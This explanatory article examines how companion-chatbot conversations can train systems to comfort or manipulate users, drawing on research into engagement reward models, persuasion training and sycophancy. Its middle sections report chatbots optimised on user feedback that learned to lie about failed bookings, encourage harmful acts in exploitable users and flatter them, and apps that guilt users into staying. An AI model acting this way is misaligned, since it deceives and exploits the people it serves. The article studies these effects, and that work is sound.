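# Dual use of psychological insight learned from intimate companion conversations

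## What companion conversations contain and why their use is disputed

A companion service is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant. A general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also becomes one when someone uses it that way. People tell these systems about loneliness, sex, illness and suicidal thoughts, and the companies store the text and often reserve the right to train later models on it. Material that helps a system comfort someone might also help the system, or anyone who obtains the material, steer that person or others.

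Export-control officials call goods and knowledge with both civilian and military applications "dual-use", and AI researchers have borrowed the term for any capability that can be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. The capability learned from companion conversations is psychological insight, or knowledge of what worries people, calms them and gets them to act.

### Companion services and the people who use them

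Replika, one of the first companion apps, came out in 2017 and had more than 20 million downloads by early 2023, according to *I tell him everything that I do* (Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues), an analysis of posts by its users. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users in February 2026, according to *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026).

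Companion conversations also take place outside specialist apps. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

Estimates of the number of companion users depend heavily on the question asked. The center counted 27% of American adult internet users, but it included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Two-thirds of this group had done so, while a fifth had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. The Pew Research Center asked a narrower question. In *AI as a secret confidant*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports Pew's finding that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for company. Among adults under 30, 20% use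 them for emotional support.

Using AI as a companion is more common among the young. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The survey found that 33% had used AI as a companion and about 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot or the chatbot had affected their social lives. In July 2026, the British counselling body BACP found that 46% of 16- to 24-year-olds had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health.

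### What users disclose

In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of companion users had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, and 73% described themselves as open and honest with it. Only 31% trusted the privacy of their conversations completely or a lot, so many users evidently confide in chatbots while doubting that what they say will stay private.

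In the written answers, one respondent describes hiding depression from friends and family behind a fake smile and telling the chatbot how bad it is. Another, who has bipolar disorder, writes to the chatbot about suicide but keeps this from a therapist for fear of a forced hospital stay. Others mention their sexuality, fantasies that would embarrass them, or shame about how they have behaved as parents. Some describe what they really think of the people around them, so the conversations also contain information about partners, relatives and friends who may never have used the service. Eleven percent had used a chatbot to explore whom or what to vote for.

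Surveys capture what people remember telling a chatbot. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied the conversations themselves in *Illusions of Intimacy*, using screenshots that users of Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar services had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used an image-reading model to turn more than 30,000 screenshots into text, then sorted the messages by topic, emotion and harmful content. Users mostly made small talk, including brief affirmations, role play and asking the chatbot how it was doing. Some exchanges were sexual or abusive, and some concerned self-harm. The chatbots' replies tended to mirror the user's emotion.

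This sample has a strong selection effect, since people choose which exchanges to post. The median excerpt is also only five turns long, far too short to show what someone discloses over months.

Henriksen and colleagues read 111 Reddit posts about Replika, with about 4,400 comments, and found that users told it about their personal lives, mental health and sexual preferences much as they would tell a partner or close friend. Azam and colleagues analysed 2,909 posts about companions from 79 Reddit forums over the year to November 2025. They describe disclosures that build up over time, from daily routines and confessions to grief, trauma and sexual fantasies. Some users regarded their chats as a kind of diary and worried about who could read them, whether the company trained on them and whether deletion worked. Such posts are good evidence of what users fear but, as Azam and colleagues acknowledge,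 poor evidence of what companies do with the data.

Companion conversations contain a lot of casual chat, but a sizeable minority of users also share intimate details, and some of these users tell nobody else.

### How a chatbot learns from conversations

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called model weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model in several stages.

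Pre-training comes first and uses an enormous amount of text from books, websites and other sources. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, including a plea for help, but it has no consistent way of replying.

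Developers shape how a chatbot replies by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations with warm, attentive replies. These examples can come from conversation logs, the stored text of what users and the chatbot wrote to each other.

A model learns little from examples alone about which of two acceptable replies is better. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. Commonly, people compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices. If it gives two replies the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). A reply that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% predicted chance of being preferred.

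A company can replace human comparisons with any other result it records. One option is an engagement signal, which records whether the user kept talking, came back or rated the reply well. The company can then have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, or use the scores to train the chatbot further. The result the company picks determines what the system gets better at.

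The model's weights normally stay fixed between rounds of training, so on its own the model would have no information about a returning user. To provide memory, the service saves earlier messages, or notes on them, and inserts the relevant parts into the text that the model processes before it replies. The information that the service stores or infers about one person, and supplies to the model in this way, is called the user profile. Adapting replies to it is called personalisation.

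Companies publish little about how they combine these parts. Henriksen and colleagues describe an early version of Replika, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that sometimes selected a reply and sometimes generated a new one. In 2021 its maker, Luka, moved to its own generative model. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and found very little information about what data the companies had trained on or whether users could opt out.

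### Logs, profiles and weights

Psychological insight learned from companion conversations can be stored in conversation logs, a user profile or model weights.

Owen is 41 and moved to a new city after a separation. He has written to a companion service most nights for four months. He is afraid that his daughter will forget him. He has chest pains, and has put off seeing a doctor because his father died in hospital. He usually logs off soon after the chatbot gives him advice, but stays for another half-hour when it asks about his daughter. Owen has never mentioned this last habit and may be unaware of it, but anyone with the message times could work it out.

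| Place | What it holds | Whom it bears on | If the company deletes only the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Every message in Owen's own words, with times | Owen, and the people he wrote about | The text goes, apart from any backups or copies in training sets |
| User profile | Short notes: separated; fears being forgotten; avoids doctors; talks longest about his daughter | Owen | The notes remain until the company deletes them as well |
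| Model weights | No entry for Owen; small adjustments, mixed with those from many other users | Everyone who talks to the model | The weights stay exactly as they were |

Suppose the company fine-tunes its model on conversations from Owen and a million other people, and rewards replies that prolong a session. The model might then learn a general tendency to ask about the child when a separated parent writes late at night. Nobody could look Owen up in the weights, although models do sometimes memorise unusual passages word for word, which is a separate privacy risk. The tendency would matter more for influence because it would also apply to people whose conversations were not in the training data.

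Deleting the logs would leave in place both that tendency and any reward model the company had trained on them. To remove Owen's contribution with certainty, the company would have to go back to a version of the model from before his data entered it and repeat the later training without it. According to the Mozilla Foundation, only about half of the 11 apps even gave all users the right to delete their personal data, and the companies did not always count the chats as personal data.

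### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. This includes a lot of harmless talk, and the dispute over companion services is mostly about a narrower kind of persuasion.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by method. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone believes, prefers or does; works by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful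 Manipulation*, build on this account and separate two harms. The first is the attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, which is a harm in itself whatever the result. The second is a harmful outcome, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulation is distinctively hidden, whereas persuasion and coercion are usually open. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in a way the person is not aware of and could not easily discover.

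In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle points out that manipulation is difficult to define partly because people generally notice nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which are standard examples of it. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which induces a false belief or an unfitting emotion, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, but Noggle finds cases that each account misses. A broad working definition that avoids choosing between them is that manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason.

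To test how well these definitions sort real replies, suppose Owen writes one evening that his chest has been hurting again, his daughter has not called, and he is going to bed.

The chatbot might comfort him by saying, "That is a hard silence to sit with. One missed call doesn't mean she has forgotten you." The reply appeals to his feelings, but it also offers a true and relevant thought. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and the reply isn't manipulation under any of the definitions. "I missed you all day" would be harder to judge, since it could leave him with a false belief about the software.

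The chatbot might instead urge him to get help: "Chest pain that keeps coming back needs a doctor, and tonight if it gets worse. I know hospitals remind you of your father. Shall we write down your symptoms first?" This is persuasion that draws on something he confided, but it gives him reasons he can weigh. If the chatbot described his daughter at his funeral, the aim would be the same, but the message would be much harder to classify. The good aim would not settle the question, because manipulation for a good purpose may be justified but is still manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between persuasion and manipulation is difficult to hold in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the health evidence but also shames the client's body.

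A companion chatbot might press a departing user to stay by saying, "Leaving already? Everyone leaves, and now you're doing it to me." Real companion apps produce similar replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o played a user on six popular apps, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 goodbyes, the app's answer used guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic. The paper gives "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" as an example of the style.

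Owen can see that such a message uses guilt, so on a strict reading of Susser and colleagues it is at most a failed attempt at manipulation. It easily fits the pressure account. But part of the influence is still hidden, because he cannot see that the system raised abandonment because his profile lists that fear, or because the same line kept earlier users in the chat.

A model that learned from session length could guilt-trip a user without anyone at the company intending it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues classify an output by its method and likely effect, which makes their definition easier to apply to a machine.

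The comforting reply and the guilt trip both rely on knowing that Owen fears being forgotten, which illustrates the dual-use problem within a single conversation.

### The argument in five premises

Few people would object to a chatbot that comforts Owen or gets him to a doctor, and training on real conversations may well make it better at both. In the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which companion chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful answers to people in a mental-health crisis. Records of such crises are an obvious source of training data for improving those answers.

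The objection concerns what else the company acquires from these conversations. The Mozilla Foundation raised an early version of it, fearing that a bad actor could use people's close relationships with chatbots to draw them into supporting problematic ideologies or taking harmful actions. The full argument has five premises.

1. Companion conversations hold unusual information about what moves people. A firm that tracks purchases and browsing has to infer a person's hopes and anxieties. Companion users state them outright, and the log also records how they reacted to each reply. Susser and colleagues argued in 2019, with online profiling in mind, that knowledge of such individual fears and desires gives its holder a means of steering decisions.

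2. Storage or training captures this information. It may survive as text in the logs, as notes in a profile or as a tendency in the weights. Azam and colleagues cite research showing that romantic-AI companies' policies often grant broad permission for both storage and training.

3. What the company captures raises the ability to influence people. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons to worry about chatbots in general: a chatbot can adjust its approach to every answer, and over a long exchange it can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. The premise goes further, and holds that insight from intimate conversations makes a system better at this than it would otherwise be.

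4. The ability carries over to other people and other aims. A model that has learned how to keep Owen talking would also have to be of use with strangers, or for selling a product or changing a vote.

5. Present law and technique do not reliably stop this. The premise covers data-protection rules and users' consent as well as the methods by which developers try to measure an ability, restrict it or remove it from a model.

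If some of these assumptions are false, a weaker worry remains. If the ability does not carry over to strangers, a company could still use Owen's profile against Owen, but an influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population) would gain little from a model trained on his chats. If training captures nothing of use and only storage does, the danger comes from whoever holds the logs and profiles, and thorough deletion would remove most of it. If training does capture the insight, deleting the text afterwards does not remove it from the model. Language models also learn a good deal about persuasion from books and websites, so the argument holds only if intimate conversations add something that public text does not.

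## What a model learns when it is trained to keep users talking

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people talk for longer and come back. Chai Research and Meta have published detailed papers on how they train chatbots on engagement signals. These papers show what a system can learn from users' reactions, although neither company tested what intimate conversations added to the training.

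### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used its conversation logs to make conversations longer. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

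The training labels came from what users did, so Chai did not have to pay anyone to grade replies. A program labels a reply 1 if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. In a conversation with 20 chatbot replies, the first 18 get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Chai also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether the user pressed the button for a different reply. A measured change in the user's opinions could also serve as a label.

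Chai then trained a small language model as a reward model on millions of labelled replies. The reward model takes a proposed reply and the text just before it, about 200 words in all, and outputs the probability that the label is 1. For each user message, the chatbot drafts four replies and the app sends the one that scores highest.

Suppose Owen writes that it is late and he should get some sleep. The scores here are invented.

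| Draft reply | Predicted chance that Owen sends two more messages |
|---|---|
| "Good night, Owen. I hope you sleep well." | 0.12 |
| "Sleep well. Please ring the doctor about your chest in the morning." | 0.09 |
| "Good night. Shall we talk about your daughter tomorrow?" | 0.31 |
| "Don't go yet. You're all I have tonight, and you never told me what she said on her birthday." | 0.58 |

The app sends the clinging reply. Choosing among the four replies at random would keep Owen talking 27.5% of the time on average, and choosing by score raises this to 58%. The reply about the doctor ranks last, and the labels don't record whether Owen slept or made the call.

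Selection can also make a rare kind of reply common without changing the chatbot's weights. Suppose one draft in ten is clinging and the reward model always ranks such a draft first. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is clinging is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so about a third of the messages Owen receives at bedtime would be clinging. With 16 drafts, 81% would be.

Chai tested the method by assigning users at random to the chatbot with or without a reward model. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who were active on the thirtieth day, rose by more than 30%. One of the tests compared reward models with different targets:

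| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training a model only to keep users talking produced the longest chats but did the least to bring people back. Some of the extra conversation apparently didn't make people want to return.

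The results also show why a company would want to keep its logs. Irvine and colleagues found that ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, whereas a reward model ten times larger added 5. They also attached one reward model to two differently fine-tuned chatbots, and it lengthened conversations by about 37% with each. What the reward model had learned therefore transferred between chatbots, at least on the same app and for the same purpose.

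In these tests, only the reward model was trained on users' reactions. Chai planned a "data fly-wheel", a cycle in which the latest conversations would retrain the reward model and the chatbot in turn. The chatbot's weights would then also store what the system learned from users' reactions.

### Live feedback at Meta

Meta has since run such a cycle at a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, Meta filtered and sampled the new conversations, updated its reward models and trained the next version. In week-long tests, seven of the eight publicly released models did better than the baseline. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

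User behaviour played a smaller part at Meta than at Chai. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked alternative replies by how engaging they found them. Meta also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues found behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and they consider it an unsolved problem to use them directly as a training reward.

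An earlier experiment at Meta shows how much the choice of training signal affects what a model learns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI assistant would give a reply a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. They then trained the assistant on the reward model's score, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

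This assistant learned to say goodbye more often because users often give a heart as they sign off, so farewells scored well. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes answered a greeting with a farewell. Labels for hearts would probably favour "Good night, Owen" over the clinging reply that labels for continued conversation favour.

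### Simulated users who are easy to exploit

Chai and Meta mostly reported averages over large groups, which can hide what happens to a few vulnerable people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with simulated users.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The training program treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, adjusted the chatbot's weights accordingly, and repeated the cycle. The experiments covered four settings:

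- In therapy-style talk, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. It told a simulated pharmacist that her plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money was clever, and advised her on avoiding detection.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
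- In advice on a risky choice, users were undecided, and those who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users took the risk.
- In political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

The advice setting comes closest to persuasion, since the chatbot changed what undecided users did. Training in one setting also had some effect on behavior in others. The model trained only on risky choices went on to lie about bookings.

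In the first round, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users exploitable, and gave the chatbot background notes, much like a user profile, that described each exploitable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice.

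A chatbot may not need notes to single out exploitable users. In further tests, half the users were exploitable and the only clues were in what they wrote. When these clues were faint, the chatbot struggled to tell the two groups apart after one message but did so easily after two. When both groups opened with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. When exploitable users liked red and the rest liked blue, it learned to tell them apart by this preference, even though it was irrelevant.

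Neither of the two remedies worked reliably. The researchers added standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in booking assistance it mainly replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking, which the filter often missed.

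Simulations cannot show how common any of this would be among real people. The researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiments show that a model will learn to exploit such a weakness where one exists. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are artificial, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out well. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was unstable, so the experiments provide little evidence about relationships that last for months. A language model wrote the users' confessions, so it is unclear what a model would learn from real ones.

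### Agreeable and warm models

A milder form of the problem reached real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

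The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, so its explanation is an informed judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

The warning signs before release were weak. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the update. The company released it based on those users' approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

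A model can also become too agreeable without any engagement signal. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from public conversations with people to be warmer, while trying to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

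The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. So if Owen writes, after another missed call, that he feels low and his chest pain must just be stress, a model trained for warmth is more likely to agree.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies to check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the errors. These models were about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests would see little sign of the errors.

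This matters for companion services because warmth is part of what they sell. A company could train a model to be kind, without aiming for longer sessions, and still get one that is less likely to correct a sad user. But the experiment used training text rewritten for style, and it did not test what a model learns from what people confide.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using manipulative replies to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye. These replies look very much like what training a model to prolong conversations would produce. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, replied manipulatively to none. The average was 37% without Flourish and 31% across all 1,200 goodbyes.

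The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm, and a few ignored the goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the companion replied with a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.2 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 more and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics had smaller effects, but all of them kept people longer than the neutral farewell.

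People's ratings suggested that they kept talking out of curiosity after "one more thing" and out of anger after the more forceful lines. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they wanted to leave, and many users stayed just to be polite.

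The tactics also did not depend on knowing the person. In a later experiment, the line "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, and the wording was the same for everyone. Knowing about Owen's daughter might make such a line more effective, but this study gives no evidence either way.

Users' objections may not eliminate the most effective tactic, which is to tease the user with "one more thing" as they leave. When other participants judged the replies, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it. The teasing replies did no worse than a neutral goodbye on either measure. If a company trained on both continued conversation and complaints, the reward model could learn to penalize coercive replies and still reward teasing ones.

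De Freitas and colleagues document what the apps did but leave open whether the replies came from training, from the developers' written instructions to the model, or from some other source. A chatbot that plays a possessive lover may sound clingy because its character description calls for it, or because it has learned from novels how such characters talk. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) traces the companions' tactics to older website designs that used guilt, such as dialogue boxes that treat a refusal as a disappointment.

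Chai fits poorly with the view that engagement training causes companion apps to discourage users from leaving. It had published its engagement method two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that showed this behavior. This doesn't rule out the training method as a cause, because Chai's system may have changed in the meantime and the characters differed between apps.

Analysing more transcripts would not settle the question. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to infer a reward that would explain how each chatbot responds. It offers tentative evidence that Replika gives more advice to users who are strongly attached to it. But the inferred reward only summarises behaviour, and a company may have trained its model on something quite different. A direct test would send the same goodbye messages to one model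 before and after engagement training, with its instructions unchanged. Chai and Meta could run this test, but neither company's paper reports one.

Real chat logs contain patterns that such training could pick up. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations that included some very heavy use, with tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may invite such messages. A reward model trained to predict whether a conversation will continue would still learn to score them highly, because a correlation is enough for prediction.

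### When staying longer is good for the user

People also keep talking to someone who helps them. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. A chatbot that makes people feel heard will probably have longer conversations. For someone in distress at night, a companion that stays on the subject may also help more than one that politely signs off.

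The company papers offer some evidence that engagement and the quality of replies can improve together. At Chai, the reward model that avoided replies users rejected improved retention twice as much as the one that prolonged the chat, which suggests that people came back for better replies. At Meta, the share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59% to 85% while engagement was also rising. Meta trained for instruction-following separately, so the gain was not a by-product of engagement. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together and conflicted seriously only when training pushed hard for hearts.

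In the farewell experiments, people stayed longer without enjoying it more, which is evidence against treating every extra minute as a benefit. Retention is stronger evidence of benefit, because people who come back after a month have had plenty of chances to stop. But it doesn't show whether they return because the conversations help or because they have nobody else to talk to.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed chatbot users twice, with 439 people completing the second survey. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at first were more socially engaged with them later. Sustained companionship also predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. People who were already withdrawing may have relied more on the chatbot, so the survey cannot establish that companionship lowered their well-being. But a company that measures success by returning users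 would count many of these people as successes. Neither Chai nor Meta reports training on any measure of how users were doing outside the chat.

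## What a model learns when it is trained to change minds

Chai's reward model learned to predict whether a user would keep talking. A developer who wants a chatbot to change people's minds can use the same method but label each conversation by how far it moved the person's stated opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models on such labels and tested them on people. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

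### Measuring a change of mind

Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a set of statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged two to ten turns with a model the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

Ratings can change between two surveys without persuasion, so the researchers randomly assigned some people to a control group. Most of this group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats, dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. If the adjusted averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

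A month after the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, so an 8-point shift would have shrunk to about 3 points. This follow-up covered only models without special training in persuasion, and it is unknown whether the gains from such training last as long.

### Copying success and predicting it

The conversations from the first experiment became training data for the second, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared two methods.

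For one method, fine-tuning, the researchers estimated each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, and details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations that had moved people furthest beyond this estimate, excluding conversations with the weakest models. They then trained two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, to imitate about 9,000 of these dialogues.

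The other method used a reward model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones, to predict from any point in a conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the user's next message, thumbs-up and ratings, which helped to stop it from memorising quirks of the data. In the tests, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message, and the participant received the one that the reward model scored highest, a selection method also used at Chai.

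The two Llama models had an average effect of 7.3 points without either method. The table shows what each method added.

| Training method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | +0.26 pp (not statistically significant) | +4.89 pp |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to score its drafts. Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

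Fine-tuning may have added so little because a single success is weak evidence that the chatbot did something right. In an invented example, half of all conversations use a better style of argument, which moves people 3 points further on average, but unrelated factors make individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Only about 55% of the most successful quarter of conversations would then use the better style, so a model fine-tuned on that quarter would be trained on the worse style almost as often. A reward model trained on all the conversations can compare successes with failures, and much of the noise averages out.

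In this experiment, the gain came from learning to predict what works, and imitating successful dialogues added little. A later experiment found nearly the opposite. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The researchers started with a small Llama model, altered so that it rarely refused requests, and fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the average opinion change by 73%, a modest effect relative to the differences between readers. A final stage of training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, labelled by which had changed minds more, added almost nothing.

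The different starting points may explain much of the conflict. A model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites can learn a lot by imitating decent arguments, whereas Hackenburg's models could already argue competently. The final stage also reused arguments from the fine-tuning stage, which came from a collection of about 1,300, while Hackenburg's reward model had more than 40 times as many conversations to learn from.

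There are also reasons to give the smaller experiment less weight. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister it, and participants read fixed texts instead of having a conversation. GPT-4's texts moved readers no further than a neutral text did, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects in Hackenburg's experiments. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that belief-change labels always help or that imitation never does.

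### Facts, model size and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied which of eight strategies they told each model to use. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out a person's views and listens, had a smaller effect than either instruction. It is probably the strategy closest to how a companion chatbot talks.

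Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With the reward model, the Llama models made an average of 1.15 more claims per conversation. At the same rate, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rest could come from better-chosen facts, better timing or some insight into people, but the experiment does not separate these.

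Larger models were more persuasive. Among open models with the same conversational training, ten times as much computing power in pre-training added 1.8 points. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI trained the later one differently after pre-training. Giving models information about the participant added only 0.43 points.

Gains in persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. When the researchers told it to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making many claims, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and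 instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

These findings weaken the case that companion conversations would help with political persuasion, since people's fears and confessions contain few facts about tax or housing. They are less relevant to personal decisions, such as whether Owen sees a doctor, where trust may matter more than the number of facts. The participants also talked to a stranger for a few minutes. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre Spain, an expert points out that they were paid and had given informed consent, unlike the targets of a real campaign.

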